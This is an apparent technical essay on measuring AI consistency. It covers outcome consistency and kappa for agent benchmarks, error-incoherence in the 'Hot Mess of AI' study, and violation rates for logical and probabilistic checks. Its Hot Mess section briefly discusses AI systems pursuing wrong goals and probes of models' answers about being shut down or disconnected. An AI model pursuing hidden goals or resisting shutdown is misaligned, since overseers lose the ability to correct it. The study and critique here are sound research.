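Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as "independent of raw accuracy", but this is true of outcome consistency only in the sense that an agent can get a perfect score by failing every time. Accuracy still limits how low the score can go. If μ is the mean success rate over all tasks, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2μ − 1)², the value it has when every task has the same success rate. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

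The minimum rises in the same way as accuracy falls below 50%, so an agent that is right 10% of the time must also score at least 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this effect in an appendix and suggest that some models are more consistent on harder tasks because "low accuracy leads to consistent failure modes".

Outcome consistency is the same whether an agent succeeds four times in five or fails four times in five. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 was 79.5% accurate with an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, was 20.5% accurate with a consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. If all tasks were equally hard for each agent, both would have an expected consistency of 0.48 over five runs.

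This matters for anyone who uses the score to approve an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a testing proposal, adopts the Princeton metrics as "fairly standard" and recommends setting minimum results before testing. It also requires testers to report task success and advises against combining the metrics into one score. Both precautions are necessary because an agent that fails every task would pass any minimum for outcome consistency.

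### Kappa for repeated runs

The February formula tried to adjust for accuracy one task at a time. The adjustment works if it uses the accuracy over the whole test instead. Two runs of a task with success rate p have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). If every task had the same success rate μ, the probability would be 2μ(1 − μ). Kappa compares the two:

kappa = 1 − W/(μ(1 − μ))

where W is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks. Now let V be the variance of the success rates across tasks, so that the average of p² is μ² + V. Then W = μ − μ² − V = μ(1 − μ) − V, and the formula becomes:

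kappa = V/(μ(1 − μ))

Kappa is therefore 0 if every task has the same success rate. It is 1 if the agent always solves some tasks and always fails the others.

The average of p² is also pass^2, the probability that two runs both succeed, so kappa can be calculated from pass^1 and pass^2 alone. If we treat the two wordings given to S and L as two runs, kappa is (0.30 − 0.16)/0.24 = 0.58 for S and (0.84 − 0.81)/0.09 = 0.33 for L, the same as their kappas on correctness. After correcting for the bias from few runs, outcome consistency is 1 − 4W. This equals PABAK, the coefficient that sets chance agreement at 50%, so it too favours more accurate models.

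With few runs, kappa needs a correction too, because chance makes observed success rates vary more across tasks than the true rates do. If all tasks were equally hard, five runs of each would give an average kappa of about 0.2 instead of 0. The table applies the correction to five of the 15 agents on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, assuming that each agent's accuracy comes from the same five runs as its consistency score. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 also lists its accuracy as 62.8%.

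| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Expected score if tasks were equally hard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Agent A | 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Agent B | 73.3% | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Agent C | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Four of these agents share the highest outcome consistency on GAIA, although one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, fails on 87% of its attempts. An agent that rarely succeeds would have high outcome consistency anyway. Kappa accounts for this and separates Claude 3 Haiku from the other three. GPT-5.5 scores lowest of the five on both measures, so accuracy does not explain its instability.

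Kappa can also show that a model is equally stable on two sets of tasks with very different success rates. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* gives τ-bench results for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two kinds of customer service.

| Tasks | One run succeeds | Two runs succeed | Four runs succeed | Four runs expected if tasks were equally hard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 32.6% | 22.5% | 4.5% | 0.46 |
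| Retail | 69.2% | 57.6% | 46.2% | 22.9% | 0.46 |

The model succeeded in all four runs about twice as often on retail tasks as on airline tasks. The kappas were equal, so this difference seems to come from higher accuracy on retail tasks, not greater stability.

### The effect of task difficulty on kappa

Kappa depends on how much difficulty varies between the tasks in a test. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its mean success rate is 50%, the variance of its success rates is 0.4² = 0.16, and its kappa is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. If researchers remove the hard half, every remaining task has a success rate of 90%, so the variance is zero and kappa falls to 0. The agent behaves as before on each remaining task, and its outcome consistency, without the bias that comes from using few runs, is 0.64 on both tests.

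Outcome consistency is therefore better for describing how predictable an agent is on a typical task, while kappa is better for measuring how much its successes and failures depend on the task, beyond what its accuracy implies. Kappas from GAIA and τ-bench are comparable only if the two benchmarks have a similar spread of task difficulty. The spread can also differ between agents on the same benchmark, because tasks that range from easy to hard for one agent may all be hard for another.

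Adding impossible tasks raises both kappa and outcome consistency. If an agent has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks, both scores are 0. Adding another 100 tasks that it always fails raises its kappa to 0.33 and its outcome consistency to 0.5, even though it is no more predictable on the original tasks.

### Findings on consistency

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low and that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it on every run. The corrected scores on GAIA range from 0.58 to 0.84. An agent would score 0.84 if one of its five runs differed from the other four on a quarter of the tasks and all five agreed on the rest. It would score 0.60 if the same split occurred on 62.5% of the tasks.

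They also compared the steps agents took in each run and found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but perform them in a different order. On GAIA, consistency scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. Some of this gap is expected, because two runs with the same sequence of actions must also have the same mix, but not vice versa. Use of resources such as time and computing power also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

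Across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, consistency typically rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder, depending on the model. It was not usually lowest on the middle level, as one might expect because success is most uncertain there. The formula can produce both the rise and the fall. As tasks get harder, a weak agent's success rates move from the middle of the range towards zero, which raises its consistency score, while a strong agent's rates move from near 100% towards the middle, which lowers it.

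Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more, but the study did not isolate this cause. Weak models can also be consistent by failing repeatedly, as Claude 3 Haiku did on GAIA. In addition, reasoning models ran at their default temperature while other models ran at zero, which would tend to make the other models look more consistent.

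### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability. They say the claim that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable holds only at perfect accuracy and is "practically vacuous" for current agents. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which developers can identify and either fix or route to people, while the other fails on different tasks in every run.

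They are right that equally accurate agents can differ, but the objection partly holds well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 95% accuracy, outcome consistency has to be at least 0.81. It can vary far more at the accuracies agents reached on GAIA, which ranged from 12.9% to 79.2%. For example, GPT-5.5 and Agent A were 62.8% and 68.5% accurate, and their outcome consistency differed by 0.24. The difference in accuracy would account for only about 0.06 of that if tasks were equally hard.

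## Measuring how much of a model's error is inconsistent

Error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between samples rather than from a steady bias. Unlike outcome consistency, it reflects whether a model repeats the same wrong answer or gives different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Critics dispute what the results mean, partly because the fraction can rise while a model becomes more stable.

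### Bias and variance for one question

Statisticians split prediction error into bias, the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance, the scatter of the predictions around their average. They usually measure variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead sample answers from one trained model many times.

Suppose a model answers the Seinfeld question ten times and picks NBC six times, ABC three times and CBS once. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The average answer is then (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). With squared distances, a measure known as the Brier score, the parts are:

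- bias² (from the average answer to the correct one) = 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26
- variance (from each answer to the average one, averaged over the ten) = 0.54
- error (from each answer to the correct one, averaged over the ten) = 0.80

Error always equals bias² plus variance. When each answer is a single option, the error is twice the share of wrong answers. If a model chooses three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the variance is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, which is the probability that two randomly drawn answers differ. Averaged over a test, variance is therefore one minus raw consistency, measured across repeated runs instead of different wordings.

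For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues add up each part before dividing:

error-incoherence = sum of the variances/sum of the errors

The Seinfeld question alone would score 0.54/0.80 = 68%. A model that always gives the same answer to each question scores 0% if any answer is wrong. If all its answers are right, the ratio is undefined because the total error is zero.

### How the ratio rises with accuracy

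Suppose a larger model has less bias and less variance than a smaller one:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Error | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence | 33% | 67% |

Two answers from the larger model differ 4% of the time, compared with 10% for the smaller one. But the larger model's error-incoherence is twice as high, because its bias² is 90% lower while its variance is only 60% lower.

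The ratio only partly separates the type of error from the error rate, although Hägele and colleagues write in a blog post about their paper that it "disentangles error type and error rate". If errors fall at random on four-option questions, the expected error-incoherence at accuracy a is 1/3 + 2a/3, which approaches 100% as accuracy does. The table applies this to models S and L, treating their two wordings as two runs.

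| | S | L |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Error | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Error-incoherence | 42% | 75% |
| Error-incoherence if errors fell at random | 60% | 93% |

L contradicts itself much less often than S but has a much higher error-incoherence. Most of the difference in error-incoherence comes from accuracy. Dividing each score by its chance level gives 0.69 for S and 0.80 for L, the same ratios of observed to expected disagreement as before. These ratios equal 1 − kappa, so error-incoherence is the chance level multiplied by 1 − kappa.

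For results that can only be pass or fail, the chance level is the success rate itself:

error-incoherence = success rate × (1 − kappa)

If kappa stays at 0.5 while an agent's success rate improves from 40% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 45%.

### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025 through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 samples for each question or task.

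| Test | Task | What could vary |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | The chosen option, or the probability given to each option |
| SWE-bench | Fixing 500 real software problems | Which automatic tests the code passed |
| Safety questions | Questions about matters such as being shut down or modified | The chosen option, or the meaning of a free-text answer |

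On GPQA and MMLU, the prompts included example questions. The researchers used ten different sets of examples and took three samples with each, so the variance on these benchmarks includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness in the output. The free-text safety answers had no correct version to measure bias against, so the researchers calculated only variance for them.

A check of the sample size used 100 samples per question from o3-mini on GPQA. The averages over all questions stabilised at about 30 samples, but estimates for single questions did not necessarily stabilise by then. With 30 independent samples, the estimated Brier variance is too low by one part in 30 on average, because the calculation includes pairs that compare a sample with itself.

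In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. They then ran each model from 4,096 starting points and measured where it ended up. They turned off the randomness in the output, so the variance apparently comes from differences between starting points, not from repeated runs.

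### Longer reasoning and more erratic errors

Hägele and colleagues ranked questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions for every frontier model and task. For Qwen3 on GPQA, the level of error-incoherence and how steeply it rose were nearly the same at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate.

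Difficulty could also explain the result, since models reason longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking also sorts questions by difficulty. Lower accuracy alone would not raise error-incoherence, because the chance level of error-incoherence falls as accuracy falls. On SWE-bench, for example, code passed fewer tests on tasks that took more actions. If kappa had stayed the same, error-incoherence would have fallen on those tasks. It rose instead, which means that failures depended less on the particular test and more on the run. Difficulty could still account for this rise, because models may be less consistent on hard questions.

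To control for difficulty, the researchers split each GPQA question's samples at the median reasoning length and each SWE-bench task's runs at the median number of actions. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half on both benchmarks, while accuracy differed little between the halves.

This comparison holds the question fixed, but it does not show that longer reasoning causes the variation. A question may have one answer that a short argument can support and several others that seem plausible only after a long argument. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers, whichever model made them. A model may also reason for longer because it is already uncertain about the answer.

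Deliberately varying the amount of reasoning is a better test of cause. Hägele and colleagues did this using the reasoning budgets that developers offer as a setting. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is evidence against longer reasoning itself making errors more erratic, although the setting may change more than length. The researchers suggest that larger budgets give models more opportunity to backtrack and correct mistakes. The evidence therefore supports treating long reasoning as a warning sign of unstable answers, but not making models reason less.

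### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions than on the others.

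They found a similar pattern in two other families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions. In the experiment with the mathematical surface, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose with size.

The online essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticizes the paper for "selective emphasis of the results". The abstract stresses that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, but by the essay's count, coherence stayed the same or improved with size in more experiments. The essay also objects to using the small trained models as evidence. The smallest ones stray from the correct path and get stuck, which lowers their variance and leaves a large bias. That bias comes from a lack of ability rather than from competently pursuing a wrong goal.

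Both objections have merit. The blog post's current heading for this finding is more cautious than the abstract, describing "an inconsistent relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence". One of the researchers defended the experiment with small models, arguing that trends measured in toy systems have often held in capable ones. But a trend can hold in capable models even if the experiment measures the wrong thing, and bias here mostly reflects how well a model has learned to imitate a procedure.

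### Errors counted in logarithms

The main multiple-choice results use cross-entropy instead of the Brier score. Cross-entropy penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option. When a model names only one letter, every other option has a probability of zero, which would make the penalty for a wrong answer infinite. Hägele and colleagues therefore replace zero with 10⁻¹², which makes that penalty about 27.6.

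Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show how this affects the ratio. In the cross-entropy version, the "average" answer is a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. The tiny replacement values then push nearly all of its weight onto the model's most common answer. If g is the share of samples that are correct and m is the share that give the most common answer, the parts are approximately:

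- error = 27.6 × (1 − g)
- bias² = 27.6 × (m − g)
- variance = 27.6 × (1 − m)

If the most common answer is correct, m equals g, so the bias is zero and the question's whole error counts as variance, however rare the mistakes are. Graham and colleagues illustrate this with invented counts for nine samples of a three-option question, scored with the original study's code. The last two columns show the Brier versions for comparison.

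| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, cross-entropy | Error-incoherence, Brier | Variance, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The first two models are equally stable, but the first has eight times the error-incoherence of the second because its usual answer is right. The cross-entropy version also gives nearly the same score to the first model, which makes one mistake in nine answers, and the third, which is wrong more often than right. The Brier version separates these two better but still gives the first model the highest score of the four.

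Over a whole test, the cross-entropy ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the question, divided by the number that are wrong. A question that a model always gets wrong in the same way adds only to the count of wrong answers. Weak models get many questions wrong this way, and the ratio rises as models learn to answer them. Graham and colleagues argue that this alone could produce the trend with model size. When they rescored the hardest fifth of MMLU, the ratio was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest, although four other measures of inconsistency were lower.

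The argument can account for the rise on hard questions but not for the fall on easy ones, where accuracy also improved. The few remaining errors on easy questions may be concentrated on those that the large models always get wrong. The approximation also doesn't apply directly to the main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, where the models gave a probability for each option. Hägele and colleagues report that the Brier and cross-entropy versions show qualitatively similar trends, but the chance levels of both rise with accuracy.

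### Evidence that models repeat their mistakes

Several other studies found that models often repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, sampling each question eight times. Since both modes use the same trained model, differences in size or training data cannot explain the results. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On GPQA, for example, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons limited to questions that both modes had got wrong at least twice.

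This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that longer reasoning goes with more erratic errors, because a model's wrong answers can match each other even when its error-incoherence is high. Suppose a model gives the correct answer five times in nine and the same wrong answer the other four times. Its wrong answers always match, yet its cross-entropy error-incoherence is almost 100% because its most common answer is correct. The two findings also rest on different comparisons, since one is about switching reasoning on and the other is about reasoning for longer than usual.

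In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) took 20 samples per question and examined the questions on which the most common answer was wrong. The wrong samples often all gave the same answer, and they were more concentrated on a single answer in larger models and in models built for reasoning. This selection excludes every question that a model usually gets right but occasionally gets wrong, and error-incoherence is highest on those questions.

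*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) instead counted consistent errors, which were the same in every sample, separately from inconsistent ones. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the total as model size increased. Hot Mess found a similar pattern on easy questions and the opposite on hard ones.

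Agents can repeat their mistakes too. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents that process mortgage applications, using two sets of documents for each question. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to make an error on the second set if it had made one on the first than if it had succeeded. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs, not random variation.

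The risk ratio alone does not support so strong a conclusion. For S, the probability of a second error is 50/60 after a first error and 10/40 after a first success, a ratio of 3.3. For L, the probabilities are 4/10 and 6/90, a ratio of 6. L has the higher ratio even though it repeats only 40% of its errors, compared with 83% for S. A ratio above 1 shows that some questions are harder than others for the model, but it does not measure the share of errors that recur.

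### The meaning of "incoherence"

The earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure simply "incoherence" and stated that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. Critics pointed out that this word normally describes muddled reasoning, not the makeup of a model's errors. By this measure, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a much smaller bias would be almost perfectly incoherent even though it hardly ever failed, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent.

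The researchers accepted the point about the broken model. They replied to the point about the size of the error by saying that they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. If a capable system's rare failures are erratic, they argue, it is at least not pursuing the same wrong goal every time. They also agreed that the word had caused confusion. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and its abstract now describes the failures, rather than the models, as becoming more incoherent, although some headings keep the old wording.

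The new term removes much of the confusion about what the ratio measures, but it is still difficult to infer a model's goals from it. When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a science question, the cause is usually a misconception or missing knowledge. Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the counterpart of pursuing a wrong goal, but high bias on GPQA is little evidence that a model has such a goal.

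Variance is also ambiguous. Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent model may vary its answers because a question has several reasonable readings or because the model has no preference between the options. Hägele and colleagues give the example of Sonnet 4, which switched between two options in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected. They chose this example as one of the most variable in the data, and the samples alone cannot show whether the model was confused or indifferent.

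Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, and had another model sort 20 answers to each question into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic held the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question on average. The test was designed to flag only glaring contradictions, so the low figure does not show that these models are coherent in general, but it does suggest that some of the variation in other tests comes from the questions.

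### What averaging can remove

Error-incoherence has a direct practical use, which is to predict how much a model would gain from averaging several samples. Averaging E independent samples divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, so it removes a fraction of the Brier error equal to:

error-incoherence × (1 − 1/E)

Averaging four samples from the larger model in the worked example would reduce its variance from 0.04 to 0.01 and its error from 0.06 to 0.03, so its error-incoherence would fall from 67% to 33%. Averaging more samples could not reduce the error below 0.02, the part due to bias.

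Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as the theory predicts, and error-incoherence fell with it. Averaging is harder for an agent that sends payments or deletes files, because it may be unable to undo an action and try again.

The ratio alone does not show whether a model has become more stable. A model with a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.04 has the same error-incoherence as one with a bias² of 0.20 and a variance of 0.40. If each sample is a single answer, two answers from the first model differ 4% of the time, and two from the second differ 40%. Researchers should report the variance with the ratio, preferably in its Brier form, which can be read as a rate of disagreement.

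Variance also depends on accuracy. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) studies disagreement between models on the same problem. It divides the variance by its largest possible value, because that maximum depends on how hard the problem is. Doing the same for each task with repeated pass-or-fail runs of one model fails for the same reason that Princeton's February score did.

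## Scoring logical and probabilistic checks

A model can also contradict itself across questions that have different correct answers, for example by answering yes to both a question and its negation, or by rating a narrow event as more likely than a broader event that includes it. Tests for these contradictions have their own chance levels, and accuracy affects their scores as it affects raw consistency.

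### How often random answers fail

Suppose a model flips a coin for every answer. Its violation rate then depends on the check:

- Negation: "Is A true?" and "Is A false?" require one yes and one no. Two of the four possible pairs of answers break this rule, so the violation rate is 50%.
- Implication: if A implies B, the only contradiction is yes to A and no to B. This is one of four pairs, or 25%.
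- Preference cycles: comparing three options in pairs has eight possible results. Two of them are cycles, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so the rate is again 25%.

A violation rate of 20% is therefore far better than guessing on negation but only slightly better on implication.

A more accurate model has a lower chance level. If errors are independent and accuracy is a, a model fails a negation check when exactly one of its two answers is right, which has probability 2a(1 − a). It fails a check that A implies B with probability a(1 − a) if A and B are both true or both false, and (1 − a)² if only B is true. If three options have a correct order, the probability of a cycle is a(1 − a).

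| Accuracy | Negation | Implication, A and B both true or both false | Implication, only B true | Preference cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 42% | 21% | 9% | 21% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% | 1% | 9% |

The negation rates equal one minus the chance agreement used to calculate kappa on correctness, so S would again be further from chance than L on a negation check.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, by having it compare 80 responses in every possible pair. Of the 82,160 groups of three, 639 (0.8%) formed a cycle, whereas random choices would produce about 20,540 cycles. A low rate does not show that the preferences are correct, since a model that always preferred the longer response would produce no cycles.

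### Habits that pass without knowledge

A model that gives the same answer to every yes-or-no question never violates an implication, because a violation requires answering yes to the premise and no to the conclusion. It fails every negation check, but a different model can pass them all by answering no whenever the question contains "not" and yes otherwise.

A milder bias toward one answer also shifts the chance level. If a model answers yes to a random 10% of questions, it violates 9% of implications and 82% of negations. Evaluators should therefore compare an implication score with the rate expected from the model's share of yes answers, not only with 25%.

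In preference tests, the order of the options changes the effect of a judge's habit. A judge that always picks the first option will produce a cycle every time if the pairs are X–Y, Y–Z and Z–X, but never if the last pair is X–Z. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests language models as judges of long answers, uses the Z–X order to illustrate its cycle test. It reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Position bias could contribute to these rates.

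The 25% chance level may also be too low for this test. The study treats a group as untestable if the middle option, Y, wins both of its comparisons. Excluding only those groups raises the chance level to 33%. Also excluding groups where Y loses both comparisons raises it to 50%.

Probabilities allow another habit, which is to give every event a 50% chance. Paleka and Sudhir point out that this passes their checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence (whether a probability equals the weighted average of its conditional probabilities). In fact it passes seven of their ten checks. It fails these three:

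- P(A) × P(B given A) should equal P(A and B), but 0.25 is not 0.5.
- The same rule for three events requires 0.125 to equal 0.5.
- P(A or B) should equal P(A) + P(B but not A), but 0.5 is not 1.

A forecaster can pass every check without knowledge of the subject. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but perfectly coherent.

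### Counting only accepted premises

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, proposed a remedy for implications that hold only because the model denied the premise. They define two rates:

- global violation = examples that break a rule/all examples
- conditional violation = examples that break a rule/examples in which the model accepted a premise

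For a single implication, coin-flip answers give a global violation of 25% and a conditional violation of 50%. A model that always answers no has a global violation of zero, but its conditional violation is undefined because it accepts no premises. A model that always answers yes has a conditional violation of zero because it accepts every premise and every conclusion, but a negation check detects the inconsistency.

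They applied both rates to models that judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, as in XNLI. If "John is on a train to Berlin" implies "John is traveling to Berlin", and the second sentence contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", then the first sentence must also contradict the third. One model that scored about 90% on a standard test broke this rule in about 46% of the cases where it accepted both premises.

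Another rule is that if one sentence contradicts a second, the second also contradicts the first. A version of BERT broke this rule on 18.6% of 100,000 sentence pairs (the global violation) and on 60.3% of the pairs it labelled a contradiction in at least one order (the conditional violation). The two rates imply that about 31% of the pairs received that label at least once. Li and colleagues interpret the 60.3% as the chance that a contradiction label changes when the sentences are swapped, but their formula counts a pair once even if both orders received the label. The chance is about 43% when each label is counted separately.

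The chance level here is about 34% for global violation and about 88% for conditional violation. These are the rates BERT would have had if it had assigned the same number of contradiction labels independently in each order.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. With 5% of the training data, a second round of training lowered global violation from 25.3% to 22.1% but raised conditional violation from 62.4% to 67.1%. The share of pairs with a contradiction label fell from about 41% to 33%, so the model broke the rule less often mainly because the rule applied to fewer pairs. Li and colleagues recommend keeping both rates low. Conditional violation has the same selection problem as other conditional scores, because models that accept different premises are scored on different cases.

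### Splitting squared error into two parts

For probabilities, geometry separates incoherence from the rest of the error. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" a probability of 0.5, and A turns out to be true. Coherent probabilities for the two must add up to 1. The nearest coherent forecast takes 0.1 from each, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. Then:

- squared distance to the nearest coherent forecast = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02
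- squared error of that coherent forecast = 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32
- squared error of the original forecast = 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34

The first two add up to the third by Pythagoras's theorem, because the shortest path to the line of coherent forecasts meets it at a right angle. If A is false, the sum is 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74. The coherent forecast's error is 0.02 lower whether A is true or false, so we know before the outcome that 0.02 of the error is avoidable.

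With more events, the original error can exceed the sum. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.65, 0.35 and 0, at a squared distance of 0.125. If the third event happens, the coherent forecast has an error of 1.545 and the original an error of 2.17, which is more than 1.545 + 0.125. The general rule is therefore an inequality:

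squared error ≥ squared distance to the nearest coherent forecast + squared error of that coherent forecast

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007, published 2009) prove a more general theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Under any continuous proper rule that adds up scores over events, for each incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens, and no coherent forecast can be beaten in this way. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that a weaker condition than continuity is enough.

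Incoherence is a lower bound on error because the remaining error cannot be negative, but it is not an upper bound. A forecast of 50% for both A and "not A" is coherent but has a squared error of 0.50, compared with 0.34 for the incoherent forecast if A is true. The lower bound also means that a forecaster with almost no error must be almost coherent.

The guaranteed improvement is in the total error, so the error on a single question can still rise. When A is true, moving its probability from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the error on that question from 0.09 to 0.16. The total still falls because the error on "not A" drops from 0.25 to 0.16. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives the same inequality with true probabilities in place of outcomes, so the nearest coherent forecast is also closer to the true probabilities overall.

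The result does not carry over directly to calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a model that gives A a probability of 1 when A will happen and 0 when it won't, but always gives "not A" a probability of 0.5. If A happens half the time, the answers to each question are perfectly calibrated, yet every pair is incoherent. Kato derives lower bounds on calibration error that allow for such cases, and stresses that a bound of zero means only that calibration is "not refuted".

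### Measures of incoherent forecasts

Fluri and colleagues used a different measure for each of four checks. For negation, they measured how far P(A) + P(not A) was from 1, and for paraphrases, the largest difference between forecasts for four wordings of a question. For quantities that can only rise or only fall over time, such as sporting records, they based the measure on the rank correlation between forecasts and years. For Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), they took the square root of the difference between the two products.

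A violation counted as strong if the measure exceeded 0.2. The last column gives the rate for random numbers between 0 and 1, except in the third row, where it gives the rate for forecasts in random order.

| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 64% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 97% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | 83% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | about 86% |

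GPT-3.5's average violation on negation was 0.34, about the same as the 0.33 expected from random numbers. Many of its largest violations came from misreading "not" or giving the probability of the opposite event. The high rates of strong violations for Bayes' rule are partly due to a strict threshold. The violation score takes a square root, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as strong.

As a baseline for randomness, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times. Only 6% of these tests produced strong violations, so most of the 30.8% violation rate on paraphrased questions came from the rewording. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

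The outcomes of these forecasts were unknown, so the study could not compare consistency with forecasting accuracy. Its chess experiments do allow a comparison at similar skill, because Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of the chess program Stockfish, one with a neural network and one with handcrafted rules, until each played about as well as Leela. Swapping the two players' positions should not change the evaluation, but it did so by more than 0.05 in 25.0% of positions for the neural version and 16.4% for the handcrafted one. After a forced move, which also should not change the evaluation, the rates were 11.1% for the neural version and 15.6% for the handcrafted one. Similarly strong programs can therefore differ in consistency, and which one appears more consistent can depend on the check used.

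Paleka and Sudhir wanted measures that are comparable across checks. Their arbitrage measure treats the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculates the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. The market adjusts its prices as the trader bets, which keeps the profit finite. For negation, if the model gives A a probability of x and "not A" a probability of y, the profit is:

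−2 × ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y))

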